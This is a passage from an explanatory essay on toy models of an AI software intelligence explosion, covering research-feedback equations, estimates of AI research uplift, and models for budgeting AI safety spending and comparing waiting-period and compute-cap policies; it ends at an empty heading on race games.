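The AI version of the model applies this reasoning to software alone. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research going into improving it. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures the benefit of doing more research at once, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

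The ratio *r* = λ/β measures the returns to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. As long as humans do the research, *R* depends on hiring and budgets, and growth doesn't explode. If research grows by 20% a year, software efficiency eventually grows by *r* times 20% a year.

Automation changes this. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then supplies twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

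growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β),

with the constant rescaled. This is von Foerster's equation with *B* = λ − β, which is positive exactly when *r* is greater than 1. Above that threshold, each improvement more than pays for the greater difficulty of finding the next one, and progress accelerates. Below it, progress continues but slows down.

If β is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes time *T*, each later doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings improve efficiency about a thousandfold.

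| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 122*T* | 42*T* |
| 0.8 | 20*T* | 3.5*T* |
| 1 | 10*T* | *T* |
| 1.2 | 5.8*T* | 0.3*T* |
| 3.6 | 1.2*T* | Almost nothing |

At *r* = 1.2 the equation reaches infinity after 7.7*T*. Real software would hit a limit before then, so the equation is useful only up to that limit.

In the long run, *r* = 1 separates an explosion from business as usual, as discussions of these models often assume. That line matters less over the first thousandfold improvement, which takes about three and a half times as long at *r* = 0.8 as at *r* = 1.2. The starting speed can easily matter more. A lab with an *r* of 0.8 gets its thousandfold improvement in 20 months if *T* is one month, while a lab with an *r* of 1.2 needs nearly six years if *T* is one year. The equation doesn't determine *T*, which depends on how much faster automated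 researchers are than the people they replace.

The choice of β matters too. If it is 0.5 and *r* remains 1.2, the acceleration is gentler and ten doublings take about 7.5*T*.

### How well anyone knows *r*

Much of the work on this equation comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its researchers call the process a software intelligence explosion. They think it would be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that needs new chips and factories, because it could happen in existing data centres.

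Researchers estimate *r* from historical data by comparing how fast a field's software became more efficient with how fast its research effort grew. The research group Epoch AI estimates *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which puts the two on opposite sides of the threshold. Research effort is hard to measure in both cases, and nobody knows whether frontier AI resembles either one.

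In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought use a central value of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and let *r* fall as software approaches its limits. Their model gives about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

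Those percentages depend heavily on judgment because the range for *r* is so wide. In the simple version of the equation, ten doublings take a hundred times longer at the low end of the range than at the high end. With a *T* of one month, that thousandfold improvement takes ten years at *r* = 0.4 and about five weeks at *r* = 3.6. The evidence therefore supports taking an explosion seriously as a possibility, but it tells us very little about the speed.

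Nobody knows where the limit lies, either. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss an estimate that extrapolates Chinchilla scaling, a rule relating an AI model's performance to its size and the amount of data it is trained on. Taken to its extreme, the rule describes an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. Tillman is right to doubt the estimate, because researchers established the rule on a narrow range of systems, none of them close to that one.

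A common objection to a rapid explosion is that training takes time. If developers must train each new system from scratch, and training takes three months, automated researchers cannot produce a new generation every week, however clever they are. Davidson has replied that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If efficiency doubles, they can train a system as good as the last one in half the time. This leaves less of the gain for improving the system, which slows an explosion but doesn't rule it out. Some improvements, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running an existing model, also don't require full retraining.

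The objection that experiments would limit the speed-up is more serious. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if cognitive labour became abundant. Most of them named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so more thinking would not produce an enormous speed-up.

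Tillman and Davidson discuss a related difficulty, which is that some of the most valuable algorithms help only at large scale. Examples include the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (which activates only part of a model at a time). A thousand automated researchers, each with a small budget, might test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. The data that would show how often this happens are inside AI companies.

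### Labour and experiment compute

The feedback equation represents research with a single symbol, *R*, which obscures the objection from experiments. To include that objection, a modeller has to split research into labour and computing power for experiments, then decide how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0 means the two only work in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas form, in which research is proportional to labour raised to one power times compute raised to another. Between 0 and 1, each extra unit of labour helps less than the one before.

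Suppose that labour and compute have equal shares at the start, and that AI multiplies labour while compute stays the same. With an elasticity σ other than 0 or 1, research then goes faster by a factor of

(½ × *L*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and *L* is the labour uplift, the number of times faster AI makes the researchers' own work.

| Elasticity | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
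|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times faster under Cobb-Douglas (an elasticity of 1), 1.8 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5 and no faster under fixed proportions. Experience so far is a poor guide to which elasticity is right. At ten times the labour, the speed-ups for elasticities of 0.8 and 1 differ by less than a fifth, which is too little to detect in a real company's records. But as labour grows without limit, the speed-up at 0.8 never exceeds 16 times, while at 1 it keeps growing. A model calibrated on modest speed-ups can therefore fit all the available data and still be badly wrong about what happens next.

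The feedback is weaker even in the generous Cobb-Douglas case. Past estimates of *r* often come from periods in which labour and compute grew together. If only labour grows, and it has half the weight, doubling it raises research by 41%. That cuts an *r* of 1.2 to 0.6, and ten doublings take about 47*T* instead of 5.8*T*. This cut is too large if better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. It is about right if the useful experiments must be run at the scale of the largest systems, where chips run out first. The argument about scale-dependent algorithms therefore affects whether an explosion happens, as well as how fast it would be.

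People who think the elasticity is near 1 or higher have a good argument from history. Over the past few years, AI companies' compute has grown much faster than their staff. If compute and labour were strong complements, compute would now be abundant relative to labour, so companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on it and extra labour would bring huge gains. Instead, they spend enormous sums on chips. It also seems clear that more researchers would have been useful when compute was scarce, which a very low elasticity would rule out.

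The reply is that useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. An experiment with a billionth of the compute of a frontier training run may teach researchers nothing about that run, so a company with a hundred times more chips may not be able to run many more useful experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether compute and labour can replace each other in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated that the two were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements when they accounted for the growing scale of frontier models. Their result therefore depended on the disputed assumption that experiments have to grow with frontier models.

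### Using the models to measure progress now

If a company can observe how fast AI is advancing, it can also run a model backwards to calculate the labour uplift that would explain that pace. This is less demanding than forecasting, because the modeller doesn't need to know what happens at speeds no one has seen.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) made such an inference in November, after METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as the year before. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that report. The argument has three steps.

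Capability depends on software and on the computing power used for training. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software progress must more than double in speed to double the overall rate of progress. It must be three times as fast if software normally accounts for half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because both the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

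Next, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relation with equal shares for labour and experiment compute. The labour uplift is then the square of the speed-up in software, which gives 4 to 9.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After some months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements than they otherwise would have, so keeping the new pace takes more labour. Cotra arrives at an uplift of roughly 10, but says substantially more or less is plausible. Under the feedback equation, a lab whose software is 20% ahead of its old trend needs 1.2^(1/*r*) times as much research to keep its pace. At *r* = 1.2, that is 16% more research, or about 35% more labour under equal shares, which is enough to raise an uplift of 7 to 9.5.

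Cotra uses "an uplift of 10" to mean that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This is a much larger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because people in a team have to coordinate and wait for one another.

The result depends mostly on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. The table gives the labour uplift needed under other elasticities, before correcting for ideas becoming harder to find.

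| Elasticity | Uplift needed if software progress doubles | If it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | No finite uplift is enough | No finite uplift is enough |

Cotra's estimate holds up reasonably well for elasticities from 0.8 upwards but collapses at 0.5. If labour and compute have equal shares, though, an elasticity of 0.5 is too low for AI labour to have made software progress two or three times as fast. Either the elasticity is higher, labour's share is more than half, or something other than AI labour caused part of the acceleration. METR attributes most of the current pace to AI, but its public report leaves out the evidence for this, so outsiders can't yet rule out the last explanation.

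Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to the calculated figure. Their reports deserve only a little weight, because people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their own work. In an early-2025 METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI and much worse tools than Anthropic's staff.

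Kwa, whose eight-parameter model put 99% automation in mid-2032, instead estimated the uplift in July 2026 from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI helps only with coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. Under these assumptions, a Cobb-Douglas model of coding and other work gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.8.

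This result hardly depends on the elasticity, which here is how well coding can replace the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking and planning. The uplift is 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.9 at an elasticity of 2. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so AI must speed up coding about 23 times to produce an eightfold rise in code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, and a speed-up of less than 5 times is enough. The two cases give about the same uplift because extra code is worth less in the case with the larger speed-up.

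Kwa's conclusion thus survives the replacement of a doubtful assumption, but it is sensitive to the use of lines of code as a measure of output. Developers in the METR trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also of little use, which is plausible now that code is so easy to produce, the uplift falls to about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. A count of useful code from inside Anthropic would improve that estimate much more than better equations would.

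The estimates of 2.5 and 10 partly contradict each other. Put through Cotra's first two steps, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, well short of double. But Kwa's data end in June while Cotra's run to October, and AI systems improved in between. Kwa also leaves out any help with work other than coding. Both estimates imply that AI was speeding up researchers at Anthropic considerably, but they differ on how much, and averaging them would be a mistake because they don't measure the same quantity.

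Neither estimate shows whether progress will keep accelerating. Cotra argues that superintelligence could follow within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds. That extrapolation requires a value of *r* and an elasticity that stays high as labour becomes far more abundant than compute. A single observation of doubled progress is compatible both with an elasticity of 0.8 and a nearby ceiling, and with no ceiling at all.

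### Why some economists find small effects

Some economists have used equally simple models to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and that doing so will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the whole decade.

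The inputs come from studies of AI systems up to about 2023 and can be disputed, but changing them does not produce an explosion. If AI affected half of all tasks with the same cost saving, productivity would rise once, by about 7%. There is no explosion because the model assumes that AI lowers the cost of existing work but does not speed up the discovery of better technology, including better AI. Without that feedback, better AI raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Acemoglu thought AI was unlikely to have large effects through scientific discovery within ten years.

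Other economists, including Charles Jones, keep the feedback but treat the economy's tasks as complements, so the tasks that machines do badly limit how much the others can add to output. The arithmetic is the same as for labour and compute. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, even infinitely productive AI in 4.6% of the economy would raise output by only 4.8%.

The results can therefore all be true at once for some time. AI software could become a thousand times more efficient inside a few companies while national output barely changed, because construction, care work and transport still took as long as before. A small effect on GDP in the next few years would be weak evidence against a software explosion. Economists could also infer little about GDP from a measured rise in the speed of AI research until AI could do much more of the work outside the lab.

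## The view that toy models should guide spending and policy

A charity has to set next year's budget before economists agree on an elasticity of substitution. How much it should spend, and when, depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, how dangerous it is and how much good the money can do. People who want toy models to guide such choices argue that the alternatives are worse, though they rarely claim that the models are accurate.

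### Acting without an explicit model

Someone who ignores every AI forecast still acts on a forecast. A person who stays in the same job because staying is usually sensible assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few, and has never had to defend that assumption. This argument came up in 2025, after AI Futures published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. A critic warned people against basing life decisions on a toy model. Defenders of the forecast answered that most people were reacting too little. They argued that if the uncertainty about AI is extreme, it has to include a real chance that AI transforms the economy within a few decades, so doing nothing is hardly cautious.

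They also argued that acting on a short timeline that turns out to be wrong does less harm than ignoring a correct warning. A person who makes the first mistake may lose some savings or a few years of a career, but the second takes away the chance to prepare or to help prevent a disaster. The argument is weaker for people who advise governments, because an adviser who predicts an emergency that never comes may be ignored the next time.

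In policy, there may be no plan that works on every timeline. An adviser should probably work with the officials now in power if advanced AI is two years away, but may do more good by spending a decade building expertise if it is thirty years away. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Jurkovic therefore advises most nontechnical people in AI safety to switch to work that could bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months, such as lobbying AI companies or the government of California. That would be poor advice for someone who expects superintelligence in 2050.

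A rough model can settle a choice between lobbying now and building expertise. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that lobbying is worth 10 if advanced AI comes soon and 2 if it comes late, while building expertise is worth 1 if it comes soon and 6 if it comes late. Lobbying is then better if the chance of early arrival exceeds 31%. If splitting the time is worth 4 in either case, because neither job gets done well, it is never the best choice. An adviser who starts at 20% and sees a model that gives 60% should switch to lobbying if the model deserves more than 27% of the weight in an average of the two estimates. The adviser doesn't need to know whether the true chance is 35% or 70%, because lobbying is better in both cases.

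Explicit models are also easier to correct than hunches. AI Futures Project defended its 2025 timelines model as the "least bad" one available, and argued that publishing it let others see the reasoning and build on it. The group conceded several mistakes after the critic went through the model in detail, promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty. Other forecasters had put their own parameters into the same model and got a median of 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028, so readers could trace the disagreement to particular inputs. The group's next version, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the group assumed smaller speed-ups along the way.

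None of this helps much if the builders adjust the parameters until the answer feels right, because the result is then just their own judgment in a more impressive form. AI Futures acknowledged that some of this adjustment had probably happened, and that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust it. But the 2025 model did change its builders' minds. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, to 2028, in significant part because of it.

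### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a simple model to ask how much a country should pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely. He at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, according to DT Next. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. They derive such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

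Applied to AI, a 1% risk of death times $10 million gives $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, the payment comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones puts this at about 5% of GDP. In general, the most that is worth paying each year, as a share of GDP, is

(risk removed × value of a life)/(years of spending × GDP per person).

The numerator contains the risk that the spending removes, which may be much smaller than the total risk. With GDP per person at $85,000, removing the whole 1% risk over twenty years is worth up to 5.9% of GDP a year, removing half of it 2.9%, and removing a twentieth 0.3%.

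Jones also built a fuller model to estimate the best amount to spend. In most of the cases it covers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion in the US, is justified even if future generations are given no value. The best amount depends heavily on the assumptions. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's account of the results, describes a baseline with a ten-year horizon in which the best amount is about four times the US defence budget. Halving the risk lowers it to 8.3% of GDP. If the risk is unchanged but countermeasures can remove only a fifth of it instead of half, the amount falls to 5.9%. Placing value on future generations raises the baseline amount to 29.5%.

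How much to value future generations is a moral choice. Among the factual inputs, effectiveness makes the largest difference in these runs and has the least evidence behind it. Economists can study what people pay for safer cars, but nobody has observed a country spending 1% of GDP on AI safety.

Jones offers a second argument that doesn't require putting a value on life. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify spending 13% of one year's GDP, or about 0.7% a year for two decades. This is much less than the 5% from the value-of-life argument, so the two arguments don't confirm each other's numbers. Covid mostly killed older people, which may explain part of the gap.

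However, the case for letting Jones's model guide budgets doesn't depend on the 5%. Suppose the US spent $10 billion a year on AI safety for twenty years, or $200 billion in all. If each of 340 million lives is valued at $10 million, the spending pays for itself by cutting a 1% risk to 0.994%. A government that finds such a reduction plausible can approve the budget without knowing whether the ideal amount is 1% of GDP or 15%. But it needs good reason to think the money would reduce the risk at all. Some research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable, and Jones's equations can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

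Valuing only people alive today also makes the argument easier for a democratic government to accept. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, have argued for spending heavily on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which no democracy could adopt as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do. Likewise, voters would be least likely to accept the figure in Jones's results that counts future generations.

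### When to spend it

A foundation with a fixed endowment must also choose how fast to spend it. If it spends slowly, its capital grows, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, may arrive before the money has done any good. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for finding the best spending schedule.

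The funder in their model wants to maximise the probability that humanity builds safe AI. Each year it can invest its capital, pay for safety research or buy influence over how companies develop AI. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and influence becomes harder to buy as more people compete for it. The model also allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder knows the date and wants to spend everything it has left.

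Cook and Corlouer tentatively conclude that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders spent 3% or less in 2022. Without investment returns or new donations, a fund would halve in 23 years if it spent 3% a year, in 13.5 years at 5%, and in less than two years at 35%.

In most cases, the best schedule does between 5% and 15% better than spending only the interest, a gain small enough that a mistake elsewhere in the model could cancel it. In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought the 2% discount rate, which stands for the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, was much too high. The same reader noticed that spending peaks after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive, and wondered whether this was absurd enough to count against the model.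 The model can consistently produce a late peak because capital can grow faster than the remaining probability of AGI shrinks. But if AGI came in its most likely year, a funder who followed that schedule would not yet have reached peak spending.

AI timelines have a large effect on the best spending schedule. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines with one who is nearly certain of short ones. The expected result improves by 40% if the first funder learns that timelines are short and changes schedule, and by 20% if the second learns that they are medium and does the same. Spending too slowly when timelines are short is thus a worse mistake than spending too fast when they are medium.

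These two figures also show how precise a forecast needs to be. Suppose the best possible result is equally good in both worlds, and the funder must choose one of the two schedules. The faster schedule is better if the probability of short timelines is above 37%. If the best possible result is only half as good under short timelines because there is so little time, the threshold rises to 54%. A model that raises a funder's probability of short timelines from 20% to 70% would justify a change of schedule under both assumptions, even if nobody trusted its prediction of the exact year.

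### Where the computing power for safety should come from

AI companies have to divide computing power as well as money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research that makes AI more capable. Taking it from customers worsens their service but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from research delays those capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait for better AI. Gan finds that taking it from customers does less harm overall if their gain once the period of rapid progress is complete exceeds a threshold, and that a company should otherwise draw on research too.

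This result separates the ranking of policies from the size of their effects. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%. If it is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. The funding threshold is the same in both cases. Cumulative hazard, the quantity behind these probabilities, falls by nearly half each time, so the two cases are nearly the same result at different scales. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore use Gan's model to agree on where the computing power should come from. They would still have to agree on how much delay harms customers and how fast safety researchers learn, because both affect the threshold.

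### The waiting-period estimates of December 2026

At the end of November 2026, a policy proposal led two groups to run the same model within two days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. One would limit how fast AI can improve AI. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would wait before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first and would let a government agency lengthen the period substantially.

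Anthropic also made two commitments of its own. It will try a 14-day wait as an experiment, and it has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

AI Futures published its estimates the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which gives delays to two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which fully automates AI research. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which AI Futures defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all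 cognitive tasks.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of figures are consistent, even though one group gives a delay of two months and the other gives four for the same policy, because they refer to different milestones and the delay grows from each milestone to the next. With a 14-day wait, each day of waiting delays SAR by about one day, TED-AI by two and superintelligence by 2.6.

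A simplified version of the feedback equation explains the pattern. Let *v* be the pace of AI progress, which rises as researchers get better AI to work with, and let *L* be the waiting period. Under the rule, research at any moment goes at the pace that the models of *L* days earlier allow. The proportion of progress lost is therefore about *L* times the growth rate of *v*. Adding up the losses from the start of the policy to the milestone gives

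delay ≈ *L* × ln(*v* at the milestone / *v* at the start).

If the pace never rose, the wait would cause no delay, because older models would be as useful as new ones. Under this formula, if a 14-day wait delays SAR by 14 days, TED-AI by 28 and superintelligence by 37, the pace has risen about 2.7-fold by SAR, 7-fold by TED-AI and 14-fold by superintelligence. For a 60-day wait, the formula gives a 159-day delay to superintelligence, more than Gould and Bostock's 126. The formula holds only for short waits, because a long wait also holds back the acceleration that causes the delay.

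The small size of the delays surprised some readers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day commitment woefully inadequate, and supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but they would cause that much delay only if research stopped completely during each wait. Gould and Bostock get 37 days because, as they point out, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

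The pretraining delay has an even smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates this. Research on better software continues during the delay, and the delay happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new AI model.

All these estimates assume a stricter policy than anyone has adopted. Lifland supposes that the 60 to 90 days start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which he calls generous, while Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier. The details of a rule could matter as much as the length of the delay. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, notes that the clock could start at a model's first checkpoint (a version saved during training) or at its last.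 If training takes three months, a 60-day clock that starts at the first checkpoint runs out before the model is finished. annawang would instead start a separate clock for each checkpoint when the company files a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor.

### Whether the ranking is firmer than the day counts

The day counts deserve modest weight. The agreement between the two groups adds little, because both used the same model, and Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. AI Futures' forecasts have also changed a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in November 2026, that they all now expected SAR in 2027. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had earlier given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

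A delay can still be easier to estimate than a date. The formula above contains no date and uses the logarithm of the factor by which the pace rises. If the pace rises 20-fold by TED-AI instead of 7-fold, a 14-day wait causes a delay of about 42 days instead of 28. A nearly threefold error in the acceleration therefore changes the delay by only half.

Amodei had also written earlier in the autumn that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days would have to be too low by a factor of nearly three for a 60-day wait to add even one year. Someone who wants a year should therefore look for a longer wait or a further policy. AI Futures had already suggested a lag of perhaps nine months in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *How to pace the US frontier*.

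The model doesn't estimate how much four months is worth. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so the two could accept the same estimate and still support different laws.

A 60-day wait delays AI more than a 14-day wait under any reasonable assumptions, so ranking those two policies doesn't require a model. The claim that a 14-day wait does more than the six-week pretraining delay needs more support. The estimated delays are two weeks or more for the wait and two or three days for the pretraining delay, so the ranking would hold even if the numbers were considerably off. But it depends on Anthropic keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, and could reverse if Anthropic dropped the wait after one model.

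For legislation, the most important ranking is between waiting periods and caps on the computing power that companies may use for capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a cap of 15% of a company's total computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A cap limits computing power, whereas a waiting period mainly limits the quality of AI labour, so which works better depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The table shows how much research slows when either one is halved, using the equation from the previous section with equal initial shares and a tenfold labour uplift.

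| Elasticity | Slowdown if labour is halved | Slowdown if research compute is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 48% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% |

Caps rank above waiting periods if the elasticity is low, because companies then already have more AI labour than they can use well. The order reverses if the elasticity is high, and economists disagree about which is the case.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a further reason to prefer caps. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli calculates that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, while METR estimates about 80%. The rest of the acceleration would then come largely from computing power, which a cap restricts directly.

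In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of AI Futures, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but warn that this judgment may well change. Setting politics aside, they would combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits. If one is much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

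## The view that toy models should only generate hypotheses

Whether a compute cap works better than a waiting period depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. A legislator could put a best guess into a toy model and act on the result. Others would use the model only to identify the elasticity as important, and would then want someone to measure it. In their view, a simple model shows that a mechanism is coherent and what it depends on, but only other evidence can show whether the mechanism operates in a given place.

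### The economists' case

Economists have argued about this for decades, because many of their simple models contradict one another. In *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik observes that economists rarely reject any of these models. Societies differ and change, so a model that fails in one country or decade may work well in another. Economists therefore keep a growing collection of models, and the skill lies in choosing among them.

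The minimum wage is an example. In one model, employers have to accept the going wage, and a minimum wage reduces employment. In another, employers have enough power to influence wages, and a minimum wage can increase employment. A Cato Institute reviewer of Rodrik's work points out that each conclusion fails if its assumption about employers is unrealistic. Rodrik calls such assumptions critical and wants economists to check them against the setting before they give advice. He told Prospect that failing to do so is their biggest mistake in policy.

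Race models similarly disagree about whether a worse catastrophe makes players more careful, and the critical assumption is whether holding back makes a player safer. An adviser who followed Rodrik would ask developers what they think would happen if their own company stopped, then use the model that fits their answers rather than average the conflicting results. Other race models depend on how long a company can hide its progress, which an observer could measure as the time between the end of training and the day rivals find out.

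The economist Deirdre McCloskey has complained that modellers can build a model to "show" almost anything they want. Asked about this in an interview on the Stanford CIS website, Rodrik replied that models still force an argument to be coherent and reveal the assumptions behind its conclusion. He is less confident that checking those assumptions will always settle the matter. The philosophers Till Grüne-Yanoff and Caterina Marchionni warned that such checks may leave too many models in contention, and Rodrik accepts that this is a real problem. He thinks models help even then, because they let people agree on what they disagree about.

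The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein gives models a smaller role in *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists* (2017). He compares a model to a story, which at best shows that an outcome is possible or that some element might be critical to it. He thinks economists should test a model's assumptions instead of its predictions, just as readers ask whether a story's opening situation is plausible. He doubts that a game theorist gives better strategic advice than any clever person who knows the situation well.

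Rubinstein agrees with the hypothesis-only view that models should not guide policy directly, but in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006) he doubts that researchers need them to find regularities. His evidence is a game in which two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named more then pays $5 to the one who named less. Since slightly undercutting the other player always earns more, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $180. Rubinstein put the game to lecture audiences at nine universities in six countries. Only about 13% chose $180, while about 55% chose $300, and the pattern was similar everywhere. He had no model in mind when he found this pattern and knew of none that explained it.

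*A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (Rubinstein 2026) shows how fragile an exact result can be. An employer may ask a governess to accept up to 17 deductions of one ruble each. If she refuses one, she leaves, which costs her 8.5 rubles and him the equivalent of 100. In equilibrium, she accepts eight deductions and he then stops asking. If 18 deductions were possible, he would ask for none. In Rubinstein's story, she refuses the first deduction and walks out. Race models also contain such thresholds. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, restraint breaks down when the hiding time exceeds 0.61. The existence of a threshold is a hypothesis worth testing, but writing the number into law would be a mistake.

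### A race game with human players

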